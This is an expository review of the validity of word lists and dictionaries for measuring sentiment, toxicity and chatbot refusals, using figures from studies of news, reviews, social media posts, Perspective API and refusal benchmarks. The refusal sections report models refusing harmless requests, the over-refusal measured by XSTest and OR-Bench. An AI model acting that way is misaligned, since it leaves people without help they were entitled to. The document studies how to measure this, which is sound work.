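The economy should be an easy subject for a dictionary, since nearly everyone agrees that rising unemployment is bad news. *What's the Tone?* (Boukes, van de Velde and colleagues, 2020) tested this on Dutch news from February to July 2015. Twenty-two student assistants labelled 4,640 headlines as negative, neutral or positive about the economy, and rated 1,426 full articles on a five-point scale. The study compared these labels and ratings with the results of five off-the-shelf tools, including the Dutch version of LIWC, and two very short word lists. One list contained only the word "recession", and the other contained 65 words of hope and fear, such as "confidence" and "panic", that two researchers had compiled for economic news.

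They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two coders and can count a disagreement between negative and positive as worse than one between negative and neutral. By a common convention, even tentative conclusions need an alpha of at least 0.667.

| Compared with human coding | Headlines | Full articles |
|---|---|---|
| "Recession" alone | −0.01 | −0.02 |
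| 65-word list | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| LIWC | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| SentiStrength | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pattern | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Polyglot | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| DANEW | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average of four tools | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Coders with one another | 0.80 | 0.69 |

No tool came near the threshold. The word "recession" appeared in only six headlines, and coders considered two of those negative. LIWC's main error was missing negative headlines. It caught only 19% of those the coders had called negative, though coders agreed with 62% of its own negative labels. The tools also disagreed with one another. On full articles, the best-matched pair, LIWC and Polyglot, reached 0.36, while SentiStrength and Pattern reached 0.07, so a researcher could not have corrected one tool's errors by checking it against another. Averaging four of the tools helped a little on headlines but not on full articles, where LIWC alone did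 slightly better.

Some of this disagreement arose because the coders and the tools measured different things. Coders judged what an article said about the economy, and could base that on one sentence. A dictionary adds up the emotional words in the whole article, including those about a strike or a chief executive's divorce. The disagreement still counts against the tools, because researchers who use them on economic news usually want to know about the economy too. The test was also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because Boukes and colleagues left out full articles that did not evaluate the Dutch economy, which reduced 5,806 news items to 1,426. A researcher without coders could not have identified those articles and would have had to score them all.

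*The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes, 2021) widened the comparison to crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) and machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. It too used Dutch economic headlines, and its published dataset, *ecosent*, contains 6,322 of them. Trained coders and crowd workers did best, followed by machine learning, particularly deep learning, which uses large neural networks. None of the dictionaries came close to acceptable validity. The crowd workers' success shows that even short headlines contain enough information for an ordinary reader to judge their tone.

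Literary criticism is harder, because reviewers use irony and often soften complaints with praise. *Examining Sentiment in Complex Texts* (Munnes, Harsch and colleagues, 2022) compared three ready-made German dictionaries with seven trained raters, who scored 6,041 summaries of German book reviews from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good). The dictionaries' scores correlated with these ratings at 0.32 to 0.39, so even the best dictionary accounted for only about 15% of the variation. Names can also distort a dictionary's scores. One book is called *Ein schlechter Verlierer* ("A Bad Loser"), and the surname of the writer Freya Stark is the German word for "strong".

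Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. On 656 summaries that two people rated, their reliability was 0.86. If their errors were random, a perfect measure would correlate at about √0.86, or 0.93, with one person's ratings. Wordscores, which estimates from rated reviews how each word relates to the rating, reached a correlation of about 0.6. It ignores word order just as a dictionary does, so the wrong words or the wrong weights must account for much of the dictionaries' shortfall.

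### Too few articles or too many

Tone is a matter of degree, but other researchers want to know whether a text mentions something at all, which is closer to asking whether a chatbot refused a request. In *The Future of Coding*, Nelson, Burk and colleagues (2018) used 1,253 articles from *Newsweek*, *Time* and *US News & World Report*, published between 1980 and 2012, that people had already coded for mentions of economic inequality. Some mentions were explicit, while others were implicit, such as a description of executives getting richer while low-paid workers did not.

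The researchers first combined two published lists of inequality terms and tested them on explicit mentions only. Precision was 0.91 but recall was 0.25, so the lists produced few false positives but missed three-quarters of the mentions. The researchers then turned their own coding instructions into search terms to catch implicit mentions as well. Recall rose to 0.84, but precision fell to 0.48.

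These errors distort estimates of how much coverage there was. The number of articles a list flags, divided by the true number, equals recall divided by precision. The published lists would therefore have put explicit coverage at 0.25 / 0.91, or 27%, of its true level. The longer set of terms would have put all coverage of inequality at 175% of its true level. A compromise between the two might have been about right, but Nelson and colleagues point out that a researcher without hand-coded articles would not know when they had found it.

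Both lists did better at tracking change over time. After the researchers smoothed the data with a two-year moving average, the yearly share of articles flagged correlated with the coders' share at 0.42 for the published lists and 0.66 for the longer terms. Without smoothing, the ranking reversed, with correlations of 0.59 for the published lists and 0.44 for the longer terms.

A trained classifier was better, but by less than one might expect. The usual summary of precision and recall is the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

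F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only when both of its components are high. For explicit and implicit mentions together, the classifier scored 0.66 and the longer set of terms 0.61. The classifier's smoothed trend correlated with the coders' at 0.69, but that figure is inflated because it includes articles the classifier was trained on. The classifier also worked from word counts, and it made a mistake one would expect of a dictionary. It filed under income inequality a 1983 article called "The Growing Gap in Retraining", which was full of phrases such as "ever widening gap" but was about the gap between workers' skills and the available jobs.

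### False alarms in short posts

Chatbot replies are often a few sentences long, and the closest comparison in length comes from social media. Macanovic and Przepiorka (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of text mining methods for short texts*, used four collections of posts averaging 13 to 15 words. Human coders had labelled the motives of buyers leaving feedback on an illegal online market, moral norms in tweets about the 2016 US election, emotions in Reddit posts, and hate speech or offensive language on Twitter.

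The researchers tested ready-made dictionaries and custom ones they generated from the coded posts. A word such as "happy" went on the list for joy if it appeared much more often in posts coded as joyful than in the rest. They compared both kinds of dictionary with RoBERTa, a language model they trained further on the coded posts, and with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which received only short instructions. The table gives F-scores for the best version of each method on posts held back from training.

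| Method | Motives | Moral norms | Emotions | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made dictionary | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Custom dictionary | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| GPT with instructions only | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa trained on coded posts | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Ready-made dictionaries often flagged the posts they were meant to flag, but on three of the four tasks they produced many more false alarms than the custom dictionaries or the trained models. In a 13-word post, one ambiguous word is enough to cause a false alarm because there are few other words to offset it. GPT-4 also flagged too many posts. On motives and moral norms, the GPT approach produced almost twice as many false alarms as correct matches. Both GPT models date from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the much stronger models that evaluators now use as judges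 would perform.

Only one ready-made dictionary, the one for moral norms, beat both its custom rival and GPT-4. Its makers had built it for the same theory of morality that the coders were applying, and had validated it extensively. For emotions, the worst dictionary listed formal words for joy, such as "whimsical", and lacked the informal words that Reddit users prefer. The custom list for emotions included "lol", which was one of the words that made unhappy counties look cheerful in the Twitter study of well-being, so a word that is a good sign of joy in one collection of posts can be misleading in another.

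The human labels were less reliable here than in the Dutch news study. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several coders, was only 0.18 to 0.45 across the moral categories, partly because some categories were rare. No method could be expected to match such labels closely. The trained model may also have scored higher because it learned these coders' habits, which a ready-made dictionary cannot do. But the gap between RoBERTa and the ready-made dictionaries on motives (0.78 against 0.33) is too wide for that to be the main explanation.

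### What a short, well-chosen list can do

Larger dictionaries miss fewer words, but they don't always agree better with human coders. On full articles, the 65-word list of hope and fear agreed with coders about as well as Polyglot, which draws on the 100,000 most frequent words in the language, and better than three of the other tools. Boukes and colleagues think the larger dictionaries picked up emotional words that had nothing to do with the economy. The short list avoided many of these. It also left out economic terms like "recession", which may appear in good news, such as a report that the recession is over.

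The same list marked only 274 of the 4,640 headlines as positive or negative, because few headlines contained any of its words. A short list is useful only for long texts, or for behaviours that people express in a few set phrases.

Tailoring a dictionary doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Munnes and colleagues also built dictionaries for their book reviews by starting with some positive and negative words and having software add others that appeared in similar contexts. These correlated with the ratings at only 0.10 to 0.28, worse than the ready-made ones. One likely reason is that opposites share contexts, since "gripping" and "dull" can fill the same place in a sentence about a plot. Macanovic and Przepiorka's custom lists did better because they came from labelled posts, but that requires human coding first. Researchers who have labels can also keep a dictionary's categories and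 train a model to weight them, instead of relying on the dictionary's own weights.

### The case for long and pooled texts

Defenders of dictionaries can fairly answer most of these results by pointing out that many researchers don't need to score single texts. They want to know whether news became gloomier over a year, or whether one group of writers is angrier than another. Öhman (2021), in *The Validity of Lexicon-based Emotion Analysis in Interdisciplinary Research*, argues that lexicons work well at this coarser level and are useful to projects that can use neither close reading nor machine learning.

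The best evidence comes from *Sentiment analysis methods for understanding large-scale texts* (Reagan et al., 2017), which tested six dictionaries in depth. One test used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews, averaging 650 words each. On single reviews, F1 scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.71. The researchers then combined randomly chosen reviews of the same kind, positive or negative, into longer texts and scored those. The best dictionary, the Opinion Lexicon, needed seven reviews to reach 90% accuracy, while LIWC needed 10 and the worst, ANEW, needed 100. Four of the six reached that accuracy with fewer than 10,000 words.

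At the other extreme, the Opinion Lexicon did worse than guessing on single sentences from the reviews, with an F1 score of 0.44. Reagan and colleagues acknowledge that this test was somewhat unfair, because a positive review can contain a gloomy sentence about the plot. But they also found an average F1 score of only 0.50 on single tweets, and they consider dictionaries unsuitable for texts that short.

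The pooled test was easier than most real comparisons because every set of reviews was entirely positive or entirely negative. If one set were 60% positive and the other 40%, the expected difference between their average scores would be only a fifth as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews, so telling the sets apart equally well would take roughly 25 times as many reviews, or about 175 for the Opinion Lexicon instead of seven. The difference between two versions of a chatbot is more likely to resemble the difference between these mixed sets.

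The Dutch news study is a more realistic test because the weeks it covered had a natural mix of articles. The table gives correlations with the coders' ratings of full articles.

| Tool | Per article | Per day | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIWC | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| 65-word list | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Polyglot | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Pattern | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DANEW | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.15 |

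Pooling turned LIWC and the 65-word list from poor measures into rough but usable guides to how the news was changing. It did not improve Pattern or DANEW. All the weekly figures are imprecise because there were only 22 weeks. A standard 95% confidence interval for LIWC's 0.59 runs from about 0.22 to 0.81.

Dictionaries may also work better than simple trained classifiers on new kinds of text. Reagan and colleagues trained a classifier on the film reviews, and it classified 72% to 76% of single reviews correctly. It relied heavily on clues such as actors' names. They then used it to rank sections of the *New York Times* by happiness in five runs. The Television section came out by far the happiest in one run and by far the least happy in another.

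### Why averaging removes some errors and leaves others

Random errors tend to cancel because they push some scores up and others down, while systematic errors push scores in the same direction each time. In an invented example, two chatbots are equally warm, and their word-count scores for warmth vary randomly between replies with a standard deviation of 3 points. The word list wrongly counts a stock phrase of chatbot B's as warm, which raises B's average score by 0.3 points. The typical random error in an average of *n* replies is 3 / √*n* points.

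| Replies from each chatbot | Random error in each average | Systematic error in B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The random error in the difference between the two averages is √2 times the random error in either average. With 100 replies each, it is 0.42, so an evaluator would probably dismiss a gap of 0.3 as noise. With 10,000 replies each, it is 0.042. The false gap is then about seven times the random error, so any significance test would make the evaluator more confident, wrongly, that B is warmer.

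This is why a billion tweets could still give the wrong sign for happiness in US counties, and why pooling may not improve a tool like DANEW. Pooling also reduces real variation. If every week's news had the same average tone, averaging would remove the differences between articles along with the errors, and a weekly score would have nothing to track.

Reagan and colleagues found systematic errors in how dictionaries scored two decades of the *New York Times*. Four of their six dictionaries ranked the Society section, which is full of weddings and graduations, as the happiest of 24 sections. The other two, the Opinion Lexicon and MPQA, ranked it 11th and 18th. MPQA's negative entry "mar\*", presumably meant for words like "marred", matched "married" 36,750 times. The Opinion Lexicon treats "miss" as negative, though in this section it is usually a title before a woman's name.

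They located these words with word shift graphs, which break the difference between two texts into a contribution from each word:

contribution = (*h* − *H*) × (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Here *h* is the word's score, *H* is the average score of the reference text, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the word's shares of all matched words in the reference text and the text under study. For example, suppose "miss" scores −1, the newspaper as a whole averages 0.2, and the word's share rises from 0.5% in the whole newspaper to 3% in the Society section. The word then contributes −1.2 × 0.025, or −0.03. Sorting words by the size of their contribution puts the words most likely to have distorted the score at the top.

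Removing "vice" and "miss" moved the Society section from 11th to second place in the Opinion Lexicon's ranking. Removing five entries from MPQA moved the section only from 18th to 15th. LIWC also scores "miss" as negative, but it ranked the section first without any correction because other differences outweighed the error. A systematic error therefore doesn't always change a conclusion, but collecting more text can't show whether it has.

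Word shift graphs work less well for words missing from a word list. In a collection of millions of English books, the 1940s scored as happier than the collection as a whole on the Opinion Lexicon, which has no entry for "war".

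## Does counting offensive words measure toxicity?

Researchers who score language models for toxicity usually mean something wider than bad language. A short word list seems well suited to finding slurs and swear words, because they form a small and recognisable vocabulary, but it can miss toxicity that uses neither.

Many of them took their definition from Perspective API, a free service for moderating online comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. Perspective is a classifier trained on comments that people had labelled. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) gives its definition of toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The prediction that people will leave is doubtful. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment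 in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. *CausalDetox* (2026) uses a different definition, asking raters to look for slurs, threats, harassment, dehumanising language and text that demeans people because of their identity. Text can be toxic under either definition without containing a swear word.

A word list replaces these definitions with a simple test. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) uses lists that an earlier translation project compiled for 200 languages. The lists contain profanities, common insults, hate-speech terms, pornographic terms and some names for body parts. A program flags a sentence if it contains any entry as a whole word, and the toxicity score is the percentage of sentences flagged.

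### Harmless sentences that a list flags

Costa-jussà and colleagues studied how often translation software adds abuse. They used Meta's software to translate 472,991 English sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. They checked the translations against lists of offensive words, none of which appeared in the English sentences. The lists flagged between 0% and 5% of the translations, depending on the language. Some of the flagged translations were serious mistakes, such as one that turned "gangly" into a Catalan word meaning "bastard".

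Native speakers then read every flagged sentence in a few languages and judged whether the listed word was toxic in context. They also read a sample of the unflagged sentences.

| Language | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Unflagged sentences checked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 (0%) | 271 | 0 (0%) |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 (0%) | 279 | 0 (0%) |
| French | 898 | 1 (0.1%) | 276 | 8 (2.9%) |
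| Basque | 4,802 | 45 (0.9%) | 279 | 7 (2.5%) |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 (5.9%) | 255 | 0 (0%) |
| Persian | 1,192 | 427 (35.8%) | 273 | 0 (0%) |
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 29 (59.2%) | 280 | 0 (0%) |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | – | 280 | 2 (0.7%) |

The figures in the third column are labelled false-positive rates in the study, but they are percentages of the flagged sentences, so subtracting them from 100% gives the precision. Precision was almost 100% in four languages but only 41% in simplified Chinese. It depends heavily on which words a list contains, because some are offensive in almost any context, while others, such as "prick", also have an innocent meaning.

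These results make the lists look somewhat more accurate than they are. The researchers had dropped two languages whose lists contained too many ambiguous words, and 27 in which the program could not reliably tell where words began and ended. They also made the English sentences by inserting words into templates, so one mistranslation could recur hundreds of times. Translations of "queer" produced 218 toxic sentences in French, about a quarter of the French total. Precision fell when the researchers ran the lists on translations of ordinary formal sentences, because these contained so little real toxicity. The native speakers confirmed only five toxic words in all the languages they checked, and most of what the lists flagged was harmless.

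The program counted only whole words, which prevented another kind of false alarm. In *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023) tested ways of marking the exact words that make a post toxic. Their method matched list entries even inside other words, so it marked "ho" and "lame" in "somehow blame him". Matches like these appeared in 5.5% of the errors made with one list on posts from Twitter and Gab, and in 31.1% of the errors made with a longer list on a collection of online comments. Whole-word matching avoids them, but it misses "stupidity" if the list contains only "stupid".

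The same two lists were poor at telling toxic texts from harmless ones. The first matched at least one word in 62.5% of the non-toxic posts, and the second in 78.1% of the non-toxic comments. Treating any match as a sign of toxicity would have mislabelled most of the harmless texts.

A text can contain an offensive word without being offensive. A chatbot may quote a threat in a news summary, or repeat an insult to condemn it. People also reclaim slurs by using them about themselves. A word list flags all of these, but human readers also find them hard to judge. Welbl and colleagues report that their raters were unsure how to treat quoted abuse, satire, rudeness about Nazis and reclaimed slurs.

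Whether a reclaimed slur offends depends on who is speaking, and a language model doesn't belong to any group. Welbl and colleagues therefore think models generally shouldn't produce reclaimed slurs. On that view, a word list correctly flags a reclaimed slur in a chatbot's reply, even though flagging the same sentence from a person would be wrong.

### Hostile sentences that a list misses

The figures in the last column of the table, which range from 0% to 2.9%, measure how often the lists missed another form of a listed word, such as a plural. Costa-jussà and colleagues told the native speakers to count only these misses and ignore anything else they found toxic, so the figures don't estimate how much hostile text the lists miss.

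Lists of offensive words seem to miss a lot of toxicity. The English list flagged none of the 472,991 original English sentences, even though their templates included "I hate [group]" and "I think [group] are the worst".

Welbl and colleagues' instructions to raters classed "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses" as toxic, but not "Poor people don't deserve to live in squalor". Neither sentence contains an offensive word, so a word list would score both as zero. Adding "poor" or "hate" to the list would catch some hostile sentences, but it would also flag advice about poor sleep and replies about why people hate Mondays.

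Lists also go out of date as people invent new insults. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, collected 974 Chinese expressions that look harmless but have acquired toxic meanings. "Android", for example, has come to mean someone the speaker considers low-class, because social media users contrast Android phones with Apple's. "Failed art students" alludes to Hitler.

The researchers tested moderation services and language models on 490 toxic sentences containing such expressions. Perspective detected 5.9% of them, and four Chinese moderation services detected between 0% and 26%. Among language models without web access, OpenAI's GPT-4o detected 56% and Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash detected 92%. A much smaller model that could look up unfamiliar terms online detected 93%, though training on sentences from the same collection of terms gave it an advantage.

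Cui and colleagues did not test word lists, but a list compiled before "Android" became an insult would miss every insulting use of the word. Adding it to the list would catch those uses but also flag any harmless reply that mentions Android phones.

### How a classifier can make the same mistakes

A classifier can take the rest of the sentence into account, so it should be able to avoid many of these errors. But it can also learn to treat single words as signs of toxicity. Abusive comments often mention the groups they attack, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" are more common in the toxic training examples than in the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues note that in Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic.

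*TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023) describes a related problem with measuring this bias by searching for identity terms. "Black" may refer to a race or a colour, and researchers can't tell which from a word list alone.

Welbl and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used such a classifier both to make language models less toxic and to measure the improvement. They trained one model on a large collection of web pages, and others on the same collection without the pages to which Perspective gave high scores. Their strictest filter removed every page that scored above 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which left only 22% of the pages. They also tried filtering the model's outputs with a second classifier, and steering the model away from toxic text during generation.

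Each model continued thousands of text openings, 25 times each. The toxicity measure was the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. For openings that were not themselves toxic, this share was 44% with the standard model, 17% with the strictest training filter, and 1% when the outputs were filtered as well.

The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the outputs that Perspective flagged from the standard model, but in 30.2% of those it still flagged from the model with the strictest training filter. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 random outputs and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic and 34% to be unclear. With a sample that small, the true share of false positives could plausibly be between about 20% and 45%.

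The share could have risen to 30.2% without the filtered model writing about gay people more often. Suppose Perspective flags 1,000 outputs from a standard model, and 41 of them contain "gay". If filtering removes most of the openly abusive outputs and leaves 100 flagged ones, 30 of which contain the word, the share rises from 4% to 30% even though the number falls from 41 to 30. Filtering removes real abuse faster than it removes the classifier's mistakes, so the mistakes make up a growing share of what the classifier flags.

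### What people found after the scores had fallen

Welbl and colleagues then asked 49 people to rate samples from each model, with at least three ratings per output. The raters agreed that the treated models were less toxic, and models with lower Perspective scores generally got lower toxicity ratings from people too, so Perspective was a fair guide to the overall improvement.

The classifier's score was a poor guide to individual outputs once the models had improved. Raters found far fewer toxic outputs among those scoring above 0.75 than the scores implied. After the strongest treatments, most of these outputs were false positives, including tasting notes for a lemony drink (0.89) and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons (0.95). Cutting an output off mid-word could also leave it ending in "ass", which sometimes triggered the classifier, much as a word list can match part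 of a longer word.

Part of the gap may come from how Jigsaw scaled the scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. There, a score of 0.75 means odds of three to one that a text is toxic. If only one text in 100 is toxic, the same evidence gives odds of three to 99, or a probability of about 3%. A score that is reasonable for a heated comment section can therefore be far too high for a chatbot that rarely produces toxic text.

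Perspective's scores also differed between dialects when human ratings did not. When Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets, the model with the strictest training filter produced at least one flagged continuation for 22% of tweets in African-American English, compared with 14% of those in a dialect associated with white Americans. Human raters gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

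The human ratings have limits too. Only three outputs from the most heavily treated model scored above 0.75, too few to conclude much about that model. Agreement among the raters was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, well below the usual minimum of 0.667.

### How researchers measure toxicity now

For years, Perspective was the standard tool. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to help evaluate their models. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used it for the same purpose. But the service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

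Even before the closure, Perspective scores from different years were hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without clearly announcing each change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study that rescored a popular set of prompts with a later version. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 language models changed. A saved word list at least gives the same text the same score every year.

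Many researchers now give a language model a written definition of toxicity and ask it to judge each text. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared six such judges with a toxicity classifier, using texts in nine languages that programs had rewritten to remove abuse. The classifier agreed with human ratings better than all six judges in Chinese, but in each of the other eight languages at least one judge did at least as well as the classifier.

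*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts that three people had labelled using Perspective's definition of toxicity. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, had a precision of 0.73, a recall of 0.79 and a kappa of 0.72 with the human labels. The three people agreed with each other to a similar degree, at 0.69 on the more heated half of the sample. GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic.

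People wrote these posts, and 14.6% of them were toxic. Most chatbots produce toxic text far less often. The reported figures imply that GPT-5.4-mini wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless posts. If it made errors at the same rates on a set of chatbot replies that was 1% toxic, only about 14% of the replies it flagged would be toxic. It might do better on chatbot replies, but checking this requires reading a sample of what it flags.

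Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise openly available, calibrated classifiers with recorded versions. They also want researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its instructions and settings. Switching to another classifier doesn't necessarily remove the old faults. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. Newer systems such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the user supply a written policy, so their results depend on how well the policy is written.

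People still do some of the rating. In *CausalDetox*, each rater scored 60 outputs in random order without knowing which model had written them, so they could not favour one model.

### Where a list still works

A word list is the right tool when the question is about the words themselves. For example, the makers of an AI tutor for children may want to know whether it ever prints a particular slur, whatever the context. A word list can be used to check this directly, provided it includes plurals and common misspellings and matches only whole words. The evaluator should report the result as a rate of slurs, not as a toxicity score. If the tutor is allowed to quote slurs, someone should also read the matches, which is manageable when there are few.

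Lists are also useful for languages in which no good classifier exists, which is why Costa-jussà and colleagues used them. Even in the languages they cover, classifiers can be very uneven. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Both words would have counted the same on a list that contained them.

Ready-made word lists can work better than a small trained model when the kind of text changes. Schouten and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to mark offensive words in one of two collections of posts, then tested it on the other. The table gives F1 scores on texts already known to be toxic.

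| Method | Twitter and Gab posts | Online comments |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on the same collection | 74.9 | 64.4 |
| BERT trained on the other collection | 42.7 | 25.7 |
| Best ready-made list | 47.4 | 46.1 |

The comparison is too old to show how well a list would do against current models. It does suggest that a person or a stronger model should decide whether a text is toxic, and that a list can help find the offensive words in it.

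## Does counting stock phrases measure refusal?

Refusal looks easier to count than toxicity, because chatbots often decline requests with stock phrases. *OR-Bench* (2024), a test of how often models refuse harmless requests, notes that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often opened its refusals with "I'm sorry, but" and Anthropic's Claude with "I apologize". In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues put 250 harmless and 200 unsafe questions to several models. Nearly all of GPT-4's outright refusals of the harmless questions took the form "Sorry, but I can't assist with that."

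### From a reply to a label

A typical program puts the reply in lower case, removes any spaces at the start, and compares it with a list of phrases. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it begins with a listed phrase, such as "i cannot", "i apologize", "no," or "it's not ethical". Other researchers search the whole reply. Either way, the refusal rate is the share of replies with at least one match.

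A phrase count depends on where in the reply the program looks. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) searched whole replies from three small models for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able", and read all 67 replies that the search flagged in one of their two datasets. The 54 replies that opened with one of these phrases were all refusals. Of the 13 where the phrase came later, nine were refusals and four were substantive answers. Checking only the openings would have avoided the four false alarms but missed nine of the 63 refusals the full search found.

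Apostrophe style mattered more in the other dataset. The program looked for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but one model sometimes used a curly one, so the program missed 20 of that model's 91 refusals until the researchers converted the apostrophes. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. Counting them raised the model's measured refusal rate for those prompts from 1.15 to 1.76 times its rate for prompts about Americans.

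### Refusals without the phrases, and phrases without a refusal

A model can decline without using any listed phrase. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives the example of a reply that objects to a harmful stereotype but never says "I cannot". A model can also decline by politely changing the subject. Röttger and colleagues count a reply as a full refusal if it only offers an alternative, such as "instead of smashing a piñata, you could decorate it".

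Partial compliance is harder to classify because researchers disagree about what to call it. Röttger and colleagues label one reply a partial refusal because it warns that killing time at the airport is unsafe and then suggests ways to pass the time there. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test that uses unsafe requests, instead counts a reply as fulfilling the request if it gives substantial help, even if it opens with an apology and a refusal. A phrase list can't apply either rule, since it has only two labels and ignores the text around the phrase. Human labels are also less consistent for partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals.

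Helpful answers can also contain a listed phrase. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, its answer began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and their program counted it as a refusal. Longer lists make this error more likely. The list in *WildGuard* (2024) includes "my knowledge cutoff", which a model might mention while answering a question about the news. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) uses a list from earlier work that includes "Hello!", "OpenAI" and "illegal". If the program searched whole replies, it would count an accurate answer about which fireworks are illegal as a refusal.

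### A check on 200 replies from 32 models

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 32 language models would refuse requests to design toxic proteins. To choose a method for detecting refusals, they sampled 200 replies from across the models. Two people labelled every reply, agreed on 90.5% of them (kappa 0.81), and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 compliant replies. The researchers then searched the same replies for 31 phrases from HarmBench, an earlier safety test.

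The phrases identified refusals with 93.0% precision and 56.4% recall. Readers can rebuild the whole table from these two figures and the totals.

| | Phrase found | No phrase found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: refusal | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| People: compliance | 4 | 102 | 106 |
| Total | 57 | 143 | 200 |

The stock phrases appeared in 53 of the 94 replies that people labelled as refusals (recall), and 53 of the 57 replies containing the phrases were labelled as refusals (precision). Classifying replies by these phrases matched the human labels on 155 replies, or 77.5%. Chance alone would have produced 51.3% agreement, so kappa is 0.54.

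Phrase matching counted 57 refusals in a sample of 200 replies (28.5%), when there were actually 94 (47%). It missed 41 refusals, most of them worded indirectly, and its four false alarms offset little of that undercount. Because the sample contains only 94 refusals, the share that phrase matching catches could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. Even at the top of that range, it would miss about a third of refusals.

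Two language models did better as judges of the same replies. A small model fine-tuned on the human labels from *SORRY-Bench* had a kappa of 0.80, about the same as between the two people. GPT-4o, which received only instructions, reached 0.88. The fine-tuned model made 13 false alarms and 7 misses, giving an estimated refusal rate of 50%. GPT-4o made 2 false alarms and 10 misses, giving an estimate of 43%. GPT-4o made fewer errors, but its estimate was slightly further from the true rate of 47% because its errors cancelled out less.

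The sample contained an unusually large share of refusals. On the full test, the 32 models' refusal rates averaged about 20%, as measured by the fine-tuned judge. If phrase matching had the same recall and specificity on replies with that refusal rate, the measured rate would be 14% instead of 20%, and precision would fall to 79%. An evaluator who knows the recall and specificity can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but only if both figures still hold for the new replies.

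### Why phrase matching did better on XSTest

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, got a much better result from phrase matching. They collected replies to XSTest's 450 prompts, and three of the researchers labelled each reply. On the 401 replies where the labellers agreed, phrase matching matched their labels 90.0% of the time (kappa 0.80). WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect refusals and harmful text, matched them 96.3% of the time (kappa 0.93).

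Leaving out the 49 disputed replies made both phrase matching and WildGuard look better. On the full set, phrase matching agreed with individual labellers 84% to 88% of the time. WildGuard agreed with the majority label 89.5% of the time. In one disputed reply, the model wrote that it could not give specific pest-control advice, then offered general information about bed bugs.

Quan and colleagues, by contrast, kept the 19 replies on which their two labellers had first disagreed. That explains only some of the gap between the studies. Even if phrase matching had been wrong about all 19, dropping them would have raised its agreement only from 77.5% to 85.6% (155 out of 181).

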